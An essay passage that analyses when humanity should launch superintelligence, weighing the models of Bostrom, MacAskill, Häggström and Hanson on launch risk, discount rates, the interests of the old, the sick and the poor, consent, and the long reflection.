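Disagreement about today's launch risk, p0, has a different effect because p* does not depend on p0 in either formula. At 10 per cent progress, doubling p0 adds 6.6 years to the wait of anyone who was already going to wait. If two such people agree that the launch is more dangerous than they had thought, both will choose later dates, as far apart as before. If both instead become convinced that today's risk is only 5 per cent, he would launch at once and she would still wait 16 years.

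Nobody knows how fast launch risk would fall, or whether it would fall at a steady rate. Bostrom also considers a version in which it falls fastest just after the finished system becomes available for study. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, also starts from a 50 per cent risk, but guesses that each year of research would reduce it by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about fifty years. He calls these estimates very uncertain and hopes only that they are within a factor of ten of the truth.

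With his straight line in the two models, the views differ more in how long they would wait. The patient longtermist waits the full fifty years, because she gains a percentage point a year, at least ten times what she loses through the background hazard. The patient person who counts only existing people launches immediately, because at a risk of 50 per cent each year of waiting would gain him 15 years of expected life and lose him 17.5. His impatient counterpart, with a ρ of 3 per cent, waits 24 years if life gets longer but no better, and launches immediately if it gets ten times better.

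The background hazard is just as uncertain. McAleese cites Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that natural catastrophes such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity. If those were the only other dangers, the longtermist would wait 103 years at 10 per cent progress. The illustrative hazard of 0.1 per cent a year is about a thousand times higher, so nearly all of it would have to come from human technology. If the hazard were 1 per cent a year, the longtermist would wait about 17 years and accept a launch risk of nearly 9 per cent. A government that put its own chance of being destroyed in a war at 1 per cent a year might use that figure for h, and would then launch long before it was in humanity's interest.

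All of these waits are far shorter than the 10,000 years MacAskill once imagined for the long reflection. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving that long, so Ord's plan to reach existential security first is essential to the proposal. Even with only natural dangers left, the model gives a wait that long only if progress is extremely slow. For example, the wait is about 11,000 years if the chance of a disastrous mistake starts at 50 per cent and falls by 0.05 per cent a year. Someone might expect progress that slow in moral philosophy, but it would be strange to expect it in engineering.

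The long waits on the impersonal view also require the choice to affect a vast future. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, doubts that the far future settles as many decisions as longtermists think. He argues that the effects of most actions fade, noting that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Where effects last, people often can't tell whether they will be good or bad, so the possibilities largely cancel out. But he accepts that searching for asteroids that might hit the Earth could be an exception. One survey found about 95 per cent of the large ones near the Earth for $70 million, or roughly $7 per expected future life even on cautious assumptions.

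A launch that might kill everyone resembles the asteroid case because extinction is permanent. The settlement programme is harder to classify. Its effects would last if its constitution really were impossible to replace, but it would resemble the asteroid case only if people could also tell, now or after some delay, which constitution was better.

### A rate that carries a moral judgement

Economists disagreed publicly about ρ, the rate of pure time preference, after Nicholas Stern published his review of the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006. Stern used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year and called for strong action at once. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had been modelling the climate and the economy for decades, replied in 2007 with a rate of 1.5 per cent and favoured starting with modest emissions cuts and deepening them over time.

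Pure time preference is one part of the rate that economists use to discount future money. The standard formula is

discount rate = ρ + η·g

where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person and η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer. Stern set η at 1 and g at about 1.3 per cent, which makes 1.4 per cent in all. Nordhaus used an η of 2 and growth of about 2 per cent, for a total of around 5.5 per cent. At Stern's rate, it is worth spending $25 today to prevent $100 of damage a century from now. At Nordhaus's rate it is worth spending about 47 cents.

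ρ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between them. Part of the rest is a forecast of economic growth, which people could in principle check. But η is partly an ethical judgement too, about how much a benefit to the rich should count against a benefit to the poor.

Stern defended his low ρ on moral grounds. He thought that being born later is no reason for someone's welfare to count for less, and he included the 0.1 per cent only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. Nordhaus objected that this replaced the choices people actually make with a philosopher's opinion. He wanted a rate consistent with the returns on other investments, since money that earns more elsewhere could leave future generations better off than money spent on cutting emissions. Both arguments have merit. Market returns show what a society gives up when it invests in one thing instead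 of another, but they mostly reflect how people trade off their own consumption at different dates. It doesn't follow that people would discount a stranger's life in the same way.

Since Stern's 0.1 per cent stands for a risk, his ρ is zero in the sense used here, and the 0.1 per cent is a background hazard like h. It happens to be the same figure as in the worked example, so someone who follows Stern and expects a vast future would wait 38 years. Adding Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent raises the yearly cost of waiting to 1.6 per cent and shortens the wait to less than 13 years. (Nordhaus was writing about carbon emissions and might not apply his rate to human extinction at all.)

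If only existing people count, a ρ of 1.5 per cent lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 10.4 years if life only gets longer, and shortens it from 9.1 to 6 years if life gets ten times better. So the choice of ρ matters most for those who count future people, and its effect for everyone else depends on how much they expect life to improve.

An official who chooses a discount rate is deciding how much future lives count relative to present ones. At 1.5 per cent a year, a life saved a century from now counts for less than a quarter of a life saved today. At zero, the two count equally, which many people who are ill now would dispute.

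## Which people alive today pay for caution?

If caution delays the cures that superintelligence could bring, some people will die waiting for them. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. At that rate, roughly 3 billion people would die during a fifty-year delay to the settlement programme, although some of them haven't been born yet.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the reasoning that leads people to accept this harm. It argues that people who want to slow AI down don't judge it with the standard tools they would use for housing, medicine or even war. It says they treat AI as a special case because it might end humanity, and give that possibility extraordinary moral weight, which the essay traces to Bostrom's own *Astronomical Waste*.

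One reader made a similar case in the online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper. The reader argued that if every potential future person counts, the billions of people now alive barely matter, and that no moral view with that result deserves to be taken seriously. The reader would say so even if AI were riskier than it seems, but admitted that the case for going faster depends largely on the risk being low.

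The same reader compared a government that holds back AI to someone who stops an operation by pointing a gun at the surgeon. Another reader replied that slowing research is only a failure to help, since nobody can sue a scientist for retiring a year before finding a cure. This distinction may matter for blame, but it doesn't change who is harmed, because the patient dies either way. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that an ordinary operation endangers only the patient. If the operation had a one-in-ten chance of blowing up the hospital, the other patients, who are also alive today, would want a say.

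### What the 97 per cent figure assumes

Bostrom's 97 per cent limit on launch risk comes from comparing 40 remaining years with 1,400, when the only choice is between launching now and never launching. The general condition for a gain in life expectancy is

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

where x is the launch risk and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the timing formula. The limit is so high because the death rate after a successful launch, m1, is only a thirty-fifth of the present one, m0. Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections or allow people to copy their minds into computers.

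The figure of 40 years assumes no large advance in medicine without superintelligence. If ordinary research raised the average remaining life to 200 years, the limit would drop to 86 per cent. The effect on timing could be larger. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting fifty years for superintelligence would then expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He replied, without giving numbers, that longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

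Several readers also objected that some outcomes are worse than death. A badly controlled superintelligence, or one that obeyed only a few powerful people, might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as ordinary life is good, the limit would fall from 97 to just under 49 per cent. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave many people alive, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of wrong goals than of extinction.

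### How many people would a short delay cost?

Bostrom's timing models assume a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. In a world of about 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual 62 million. The models get the average lifespan right but place many deaths too early, because they give a child the same chance of dying this year as her great-grandmother.

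This matters for short delays because the timing formula uses the death rate at the launch date. A more realistic guess for the next two decades seems to be that about 1 per cent of today's surviving population would die each year. At that rate, if the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, with no time preference and no improvement in the quality of life, the best wait for existing people is about 17 years rather than 9.4.

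People alive today also gain from caution, because a failed launch would kill them. With 8 billion people, each percentage point of launch risk means 80 million expected deaths. In the example, the first year of safety work lowers the risk from 50 to 45 per cent, which prevents 400 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die during that year, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the delay deprives about 31 million people of the long life they would have had. For existing people as a group, the first year of caution therefore saves about 13 lives for each one lost.

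After 17 years the risk is about 8 per cent, and another year of work removes less than one percentage point, so the gains and losses to existing people are about equal. The objection that caution harms people alive today is therefore weak for the early years of a delay and much stronger for the later ones. On these numbers, more than thirty years of a fifty-year wait would leave existing people as a group worse off.

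Economists have also studied how much safety people should want for their own sake. Hall and Jones (2007), whom Bostrom cites, argued that as societies get richer, extra consumption loses value faster than extra years of life, so people spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. Jones (2016) extended the argument to show that a rich society might do well to restrain its growth to stay safer. Jones (2024) considered how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause human extinction in any given year. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If the AI also lowers death rates, people should tolerate far more risk. Living people therefore have a good selfish reason to be careful with an AI that only makes them richer, and a weaker one if it might also save their lives.

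### The old, the sick and the poor

An average over everyone alive hides large differences. Bostrom observes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He doesn't work out separate dates for them, but his formula can be used to do so by replacing the average death rate with each person's own.

The people in the table are hypothetical. Each faces a launch risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, has no time preference, and expects a successful launch to make life longer but no better.

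| Person today | Yearly risk of dying at the preferred date | Accepted launch risk | Preferred wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.3%, at age 50 | 2% | 30 years |
| 60-year-old | 2%, at age 71 | 15% | 11 years |
| 85-year-old | 10%, at age 85 | 48% | 4 months |

A patient with a life expectancy of one year would launch immediately at any risk below 90 per cent. The patient and the 85-year-old would almost certainly be dead by the date that suits the 20-year-old.

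The youngest and oldest people in the table prefer delays that differ by about thirty years, even though they may have exactly the same values. That is slightly more than the 28-year gap between the patient longtermist and the average existing person in Bostrom's and Binder's models. So a 20-year-old may support a long delay because she is a longtermist or only because of her age.

In the model, a healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that everyone would have after a successful launch, so she loses nothing by waiting another year. If healthy 20-year-olds always made the decision, and life were no better after the launch, they would never launch while any risk remained. Each group would plan to launch later, but by then a new group of 20-year-olds would be in charge.

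Bostrom raises a milder version of this worry in a footnote. If the people with influence over the launch are never very old or very sick, each new group of them could have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Option preservation might well require such a body, because somebody has to stop everyone else from permanently deciding the future.

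Being poor affects the preferred date less than being old. A comfortable person who expects a successful launch to make life twice as good would wait 6.7 years, while a poor person who expects it to make life ten times as good would wait 4.1. Both figures assume a discount rate of 3 per cent a year and the average death rate in Bostrom's model. If neither person discounted the future, they would choose almost the same date, because both would care mainly about living to see the launch succeed.

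Poor people also tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The difference in average remaining years of life is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that it doesn't disappear.

All of this assumes that the poor would get the new medicine as soon as the rich. Bostrom accepts that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, but leaves that question aside. Suppose only one person in ten received the treatment and everyone else kept their remaining 40 years. An immediate launch would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77 per cent. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives without any benefit, and if most of them were poor, it would be odd to say that an early launch helps the poor.

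### Priority for the worse off

Many people hold the prioritarian view that a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the worse off have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and because the old and sick can't wait for better odds.

Giving some people priority in the formula means weighting their death rates more heavily in the average. Suppose a tenth of the population has a yearly death rate of 6 per cent at the launch date and the rest have a rate of 0.4 per cent. The average is then about 1 per cent, and the best wait is nearly 18 years. If the first group's interests count double, the weighted average rises to about 1.4 per cent and the best wait falls to about 14 years.

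But are the old worse off than the young? Bostrom compares several ways of deciding this:

- By remaining years, the old are worse off, because they have fewer left. This shortens the preferred delay.
- By years already lived, the young are worse off, which lengthens it.
- By total lifespan, the answer depends on the country. In rich countries, if life expectancy goes on rising at recent rates, people now around 80 will have the shortest lives in total, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very old have already outlived most of their generation. This shortens the delay. In poor countries high infant mortality makes the result unclear.

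Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill each of them at age 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him to give the 10-year-old a stronger claim merely for having lived less.

Another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", reverses the argument for speed. On this view, it's bad to die before about 70, but living much longer than that adds little, just as there is no point in pouring more water into a full cup. Most of the 1,400 years are then worth almost nothing, so the old have little to gain or lose in a launch, while the young could lose the years that matter most.

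As a rough calculation, suppose a woman of 20 can expect to live for 47 of the 50 years before she turns 70. A successful launch would lower her death rate and raise that to 49. If only those years count and life gets no better, she should refuse an immediate launch with a risk above about 4 per cent, even if the only alternative is never to launch. If the launch would also make life twice as good, she could accept a risk of up to 52 per cent. So the full-cup view supports much more caution, but mainly for people who don't expect life to improve much.

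Bostrom thinks the view appeals to people because old age often brings illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which superintelligent medicine might remove. Even now, old people often want to go on living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance to lose time.

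This is good evidence that sick 80-year-olds value their lives. It is weaker evidence about whether the thousandth year of a life would be worth as much as the thirtieth, and it doesn't refute the view that old people value life as much as the young do but have already had their fair share of it. The example of the genetic condition doesn't refute that view either, because both patients are well under 70 and would die at the same age. A choice between saving a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old would be a harder test, and many people would save the 20-year-old.

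### What living people want besides a longer life

The models count years of life and their quality. Readers objected that living people also want their children to be happy and the world to go on. Bostrom agreed that they do, and replied that concern for children and grandchildren favours a later launch, but that people also love their parents and grandparents, who need an earlier one. In the paper he guesses that these concerns roughly cancel out.

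A wish for humanity to survive doesn't cancel out in the same way, since few people want the opposite. Bostrom left it for an analysis of extinction risk, which he hasn't written and told readers he might never write. One reader estimated its effect by supposing that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the example of a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, someone willing to do so could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, which would reduce the risk of killing everyone from 18.6 to 6.3 per cent.

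It isn't clear how much people would give up for the future. A defender of Bostrom's approach pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the plainest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. A critic answered that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead. Bostrom replied that they spend far less on such things than on the present population, and often leave large debts to the next generation. This evidence suggests that people care about the future to some extent, but it doesn't show how many years of their own lives they would trade for it.

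In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about the risks of AI, makes the broader complaint that the analysis replaces what people prefer with what would supposedly be good for them. He himself cares about future generations, and the models give no weight to that. He also suspects that ordinary people would be appalled by an offer of a 1,000-year life in return for even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, though this is a guess and not a survey result. He considers it paternalistic to tell them that they would want the gamble if they understood their own interests, and he rejects such paternalism when the stakes are this high.

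A reader raised the same problem using one of Bostrom's footnotes, which lets the launch risk be read as the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. In the simplest model, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that certain killing horrible, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the 97 per cent risk to everyone is worse, because it would probably leave no one to have descendants.

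Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant the simple model to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. It covers only the effect on life expectancy, and his later models include some of what it omits. He added that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. Some egalitarians would also object to giving a few people enormously long lives and the rest nothing, even if the lottery were fair.

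The reader answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If a 50 per cent risk falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the model is when the risk is still 32 per cent. By the model's standards, such a launch is no worse than killing about a third of humanity to benefit the rest.

The comparison shows that expected years of life can't be all that matters, though it doesn't prove that an early launch is wrong. A patient may accept a one-in-three chance of dying in surgery because the life at risk is her own, but nobody can accept that risk on behalf of 8 billion others just because it raises their average expected years of life.

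For this reason Häggström wants people to give informed consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody builds superintelligence, but he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. He finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. When a reader raised a related objection in the online discussion, Bostrom said one can work out how a decision would affect people's interests without settling who should make it. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

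It is not obvious which side a vote would favour. The old and sick could lose to a younger majority that has time to wait. Delay can also lack consent. If most people wanted an early launch, a body that kept options open for fifty years would be overriding them.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

Häggström wrote his essay partly as a warning about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published early in 2026, Amodei described many ways powerful AI could go wrong but, in Häggström's account, still insisted on advancing its capabilities. Häggström feared Bostrom's argument would encourage Amodei to go faster. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei was calling for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress.

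Suppose the leading developers agreed to delay launch by one or two years. The table shows how many percentage points the delay would have to take off the launch risk for the average living person to gain. It assumes 1,400 years of life after a successful launch, no time preference and no change in the quality of life. The first two columns of results use the actual number of deaths, and the last two use Bostrom's constant rate of 2.5 per cent.

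| Launch risk without the delay | One year, actual deaths | Two years, actual deaths | One year, 2.5% rate | Two years, 2.5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.7 | 1.4 | No reduction is enough | No reduction is enough |

At the actual death rate, someone who thinks the launch risk is 50 per cent should welcome a two-year delay even if it reduces the risk very little, while someone who thinks it is 2 per cent should want the delay only if it removes most of the danger. If the risk is below 0.7 per cent, even a one-year delay that made the launch perfectly safe would leave the average living person worse off. So people who care only about those alive today can disagree about delay because they disagree about the risk.

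The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest in the weeks or months after researchers first have a system capable of superintelligence to study, and to stay fairly fast for about a year after that. A pause then would improve safety more for each person who dies waiting than a pause several years earlier. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the capability quickly and then be ready to stop briefly before using it widely.

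He most favours a pause in which a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, though he estimates that present leads are only a few months. A government ban or an international agreement could last longer, but either could push development into military or secret programmes. A short moratorium might become permanent in practice, and the system needed to enforce a worldwide ban could move the world towards totalitarianism. Either result would close off futures that option preservation is meant to keep open.

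## Does postponing decisions suit those who expect values to improve?

Anyone who would wait fifty years to make a decision has to believe that people will be better at making it by then. MacAskill supports this belief with the example of Aristotle in one of the 2018 interviews that MichaelA collected. He describes Aristotle as very intelligent, deeply committed to morality and far ahead of his time on many issues. Yet Aristotle defended slavery, because he thought some people could not have good things in life without it. MacAskill infers that we probably hold views that later generations will find just as abominable, so we should do more moral philosophy and keep our options open.

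He doesn't number the premises, but the argument seems to need four:

1. Past generations, including their best moral thinkers, made grave moral errors.
2. We probably make errors just as grave.
3. Reflection tends to correct such errors.
4. People who decide later will act on the corrections.

A correction happens only if we are wrong, reflection reveals the error, and later people act on what they have learned. Someone who doubts any of these steps will think a correction less likely. The percentages in the table are invented, and each person after the first doubts one step.

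| Person | We are gravely wrong | Reflection would reveal it | Later people would act on it | Chance of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects values to improve | 90% | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| Thinks she already has the truth | 5% | 60% | 60% | 2% |
| Doubts that reasons change values | 90% | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| Distrusts those who will hold power | 90% | 60% | 10% | 5% |

Suppose a correction would do ten times as much good as the delay does harm. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a correction is at least 10 per cent, and only the first person thinks it is that high. The others would act now, even if they ignored the risk that later people might overturn a good choice.

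Aristotle's defence of slavery is strong evidence that intelligent, decent people can be badly wrong, but weaker evidence that values improve over time. We judge him by our own values, and any society will think its ancestors were mistaken wherever its values have changed, whether or not it had good reasons for the change. If our descendants came to accept slavery again, they would think our horror of it was a strange prejudice. Better evidence of progress is that we can explain what was wrong with Aristotle's argument, and that enslaved people had objections to slavery all along.

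*The Long (Self-)Correction* makes a case for waiting that requires less faith in reflection. It argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and so aren't ready to build extremely powerful technology. Fixing these flaws would take a long time and might not work, but even a small chance of success can justify a delay if acting now is likely enough to go badly. If a correction would gain thirty times as much as waiting would lose, everyone in the table except the person who thinks she knows the truth would wait.

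### People who think they already know

Someone who is sure that her religion has revealed how people should live has little to gain from fifty years of debate. She can accept that Aristotle was wrong about slavery and explain it by saying that he lacked the revelation. If a later generation abandons her faith, she will think it has lost something, however carefully it reasoned. A convinced utilitarian or libertarian could take the same attitude. (Many religious people, on the other hand, think that believers are still learning what their tradition requires, and they might welcome more time.)

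Her objection to waiting is strongest if she would write the constitution herself, but usually she wouldn't. If the settlement programme starts now, its constitution will reflect the values of whoever controls the superintelligence. A member of a small religious group may well prefer leaving the question open to having someone else settle it permanently, especially if she expects her group to gain influence in the meantime.

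She may also object to the way the question would be settled. MacAskill wants people to avoid committing themselves to one moral method and to promote only what seems good on almost any view, such as greater intelligence, knowledge, empathy and cooperation. But a long debate favours one method, argument. Hanson told the podcast host Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, that the Amish and strictly Orthodox Haredi Jews keep their promises and help their neighbours but do not value open intellectual inquiry. Someone who trusts scripture or the elders of her community more than clever arguments would see a procedure in which the better argument wins as biased from the start.

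### What "better values" could mean

Moral realists believe that facts about right and wrong exist and do not depend on what anyone thinks. For them, values improve by getting closer to those facts, so expecting values to improve is a forecast that can be right or wrong in the same way as a forecast about medicine.

If there are no such facts, later values can be better only by somebody's standards. A natural standard is what a person would endorse if she knew more and had longer to think. This gives her a reason to want time for her own reflection, but less reason to leave the decision to people born decades later, who will start reflecting from different values.

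Suppose most people today want other planets left wild, while most people in fifty years will want to fill them with new minds. If there is a moral fact about this, at least one generation is mistaken, and waiting may help people find out which. If there is no such fact, both generations may have reasoned perfectly, and waiting only changes which of them decides.

MacAskill leaves open whether moral realism is true and hopes that a long reflection would provide some evidence. If very well-informed people with vast amounts of time did not converge on one answer, he would be more doubtful that a right answer exists. He also considers dividing the universe into ten billion equal shares, one for each person, and letting people trade. He thinks this would probably turn out well, but hesitates because many people might miss the correct answer, if there is one. His preference for a long debate over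 an early division therefore depends partly on the possibility that moral realism is true.

Agreement would be good evidence about ethics only if people reached it independently. Hanson thinks that ambitious members of the elite already behave alike all over the world because they want to show they would fit into any international organisation. If a worldwide debate ended in agreement for reasons like that, we would learn very little from it.

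Even if moral facts exist, people may not act on them. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine an immortal dictator who learns what is good and doesn't care. If he feared that moral knowledge would change his wishes, he could avoid hearing the arguments, or commit his resources so that he could not redirect them later.

They also consider a more hopeful argument, which is that great wealth makes people generous. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

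U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral aims. Each extra unit spent on herself adds less than the one before, but each unit spent on moral aims adds the same amount. For example, let f(x) be 100·ln(x) and g(y) be y. She will then spend 100 on herself and everything else on moral aims. With a fortune of 1,000, she spends 10 per cent on herself; with a fortune of a million, she spends 0.01 per cent. Even a weak concern for the good would eventually direct nearly all of her resources.

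MacAskill and Assadi give two reasons for doubting that this would produce a near-best future. Some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as a hobby. People's moral aims may also be wrong. For example, a society might build endless temples to its god, and its members would not see this as a mistake. Wealth may make later people more willing to act on their moral views, but it gives us little reason to think those views will be correct.

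In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker (2020) doubts that there is a single best answer to find. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some worthwhile ways of life exclude one another. Stocker's examples are the classical and Christian ideals, which nobody has managed to combine in one state in two thousand years, and the very different virtues of Athens and Sparta. If Berlin was right, people might still learn from a long reflection what they would lose under each way of life, but they couldn't use it to determine which loss to accept.

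### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. He thought that anyone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one has treated the first as a mere container for beauty.

The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains the essay, expresses it as a condition for replacing an existing thing x with a new thing y:

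y − x > Δ(x)

Here x and y are the values of the two things in themselves, and Δ(x) is the extra weight x gets because it exists. If an old town is worth 100 and its extra weight is 20, people should replace it only with a town worth more than 120.

Someone with this bias would join supporters of option preservation in holding back the settlement programme, but for a different reason. Option preservation keeps the old town standing so that later people can decide whether to replace it, whereas Cohen's conservative hopes they won't replace it, even if they discover that a new town would be somewhat better. He can agree that reflection improves people's judgement of what is valuable and still deny that they should always exchange what they have for something better. A long reflection might also persuade later generations that he was right.

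Bader also shows that what a conservative should want depends on the order of events. Suppose three possible towns are worth 100, 110 and 125, and whichever one exists gets an extra weight of 20. A conservative who lives in the first town should replace it with the third, which is 25 better, but not with the second, which is only 10 better. If somebody replaces the first town with the second anyway, she should keep the second, because the third is only 15 better. After fifty years of ordinary change, people who followed Cohen's principle might therefore be defending whatever had replaced the things today's conservatives love.

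In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) makes a related objection. He imagines that All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen admired, starts hosting children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. If the result still has some value, Cohen's principle provides a reason to preserve it but no reason to restore the old college. Nebel contrasts this with Samuel Scheffler's view that we have reason to preserve the valuable things that we value. Scheffler thinks that such valuing involves attachment, and that nobody can be attached to something that doesn't exist yet. On his view, people today may have reasons to protect their world that their successors will lack, which gives a conservative good reason to worry about leaving the choice to those successors.

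The conflict may be smaller than these examples suggest. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who want to maximize value can explain many of Cohen's cases, because an object's historical significance can be part of its value. If so, later people with better values would take the old town's history into account before demolishing it.

### Does culture follow reasons?

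Hanson (2024) doubts that reflection corrects errors. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, he worries that rapid changes in cultural norms are "not mostly driven by reason". He explained this to Ivan by comparing cultures to living things that have to keep up with a changing environment. Whether they keep up depends on how many different cultures there are, how severely bad customs harm them, how fast conditions change, and how fast the cultures change on their own.

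According to Hanson, the world in 1700 had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of roughly a thousand people each. Most lived close to starvation, so a harmful custom could soon destroy the culture that adopted it. They also tried hard not to change, and the world economy took about a thousand years to double. It now doubles in less than twenty years. Nations have absorbed the villages, their elites share nearly a single culture, and wealth and peace allow harmful customs to last for generations. Hanson expects a decline like that of the Roman Empire, after which fast-growing religious communities such as the Amish would replace today's dominant culture. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* replies that the Amish would also change as they grew, and might rediscover liberal values.

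Hanson's story is plausible as a sketch, but he has few measurements to support it. When Ivan asked for an index of cultural variety, Hanson answered that its different dimensions are hard to weigh against each other. He also judges cultures by whether they survive and grow, which is different from whether their values are good. A society can grow by conquering its neighbours, and the harsh competition of 1700 did not end slavery. So even if Hanson is right that modern culture adapts badly, it doesn't follow that its morals are getting worse.

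In the two-period model, a patient person who fears drift would give something up to settle the question now. Hanson also fears drift, but he considers stopping change neither feasible nor particularly desirable. He would rather pick the few features of present culture that he values most, such as open inquiry, and combine them with a way of life that can survive. So people who fear drift won't necessarily support lock-in. They may trust the process that would fix today's values even less than they trust their descendants.

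### Wanting change

Expecting values to improve is different from wanting them to change. Hanson says that around 1900 many artists, writers and political activists began to seek cultural changes because the changes were new and provocative. Youth movements later did much the same. In surveys he has run, the young eventually win at least three-quarters of their conflicts with the old.

Suppose people postponed the settlement programme for fifty years, debated everything, and ended up with exactly the values they have today. This would disappoint someone who wanted change for its own sake, but it could satisfy someone who hoped for better values, because people would now have better grounds for theirs. So preserving options doesn't particularly suit people who want change for its own sake, and a long reflection that kept society stable might suit them very badly.

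Postponing decisions may also disappoint reformers who want a specific change now. They can accept that present morality contains grave errors, but they think they already know some of them and see no reason why the victims should wait for a worldwide debate to confirm that these are errors. During a long delay, existing owners and governments would also keep what they have unless ordinary politics took it from them.

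Stocker quotes Alexander Herzen, a Russian radical who wrote after the failed revolutions of 1848. Herzen attacked those who demanded sacrifices for distant progress, asking whether living people should have to be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, supporting a floor for others to dance on some day. Stocker makes the same complaint on behalf of the generations who would live through a long reflection.

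MacAskill's partial answer is that humanity might deal with poverty and other especially bad problems before reaching the long reflection. Option preservation also restricts only irreversible steps, and people can reverse most reforms. For example, a government can raise the minimum wage this year and lower it in five years.

But reformers intend some of their most important achievements to be permanent. A constitutional ban on slavery is meant to survive changes in public opinion, and under a strict rule against irreversible steps, that permanence would count against it. A supporter of option preservation could reply that slavery takes options away from the people it enslaves, so a ban opens more futures than it closes. This reply is harder to use for the legal rights of digital minds, which MacAskill and Assadi list among the decisions that could become locked in. Whether a permanent grant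 of rights opens more futures than it closes depends on whether the minds themselves count morally, so people would have to settle at least part of that question before they could tell which policy kept more options open.

### Who would enforce the wait?

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, calls the proposal "spectacularly bad". He argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Many people's small choices tend to go in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to a change that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks the body responsible could fairly be called a "world government".

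He also fears that the wait might never end. People would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a large supermajority, as Ord suggests for irreversible choices, a minority could prolong it indefinitely. With a threshold of 80 per cent, slightly more than 20 per cent of people could do so, causing the kind of lock-in that the policy was meant to prevent.

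Defenders of the long reflection can reply that the alternatives may be worse. AI might destroy humanity, or economic competition might reward people for editing copies of human minds until little that we value remained. They can also point out that people lived in fairly static societies for most of history. But change was slow then mainly because people had few means of speeding it up, whereas a future government would have to stop people from using means they already had.

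Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think more about especially important choices. A twenty-year ban on claiming resources in space might qualify. His criticism is therefore much more damaging to a 10,000-year reflection than to the modest delays MacAskill proposed in 2025.

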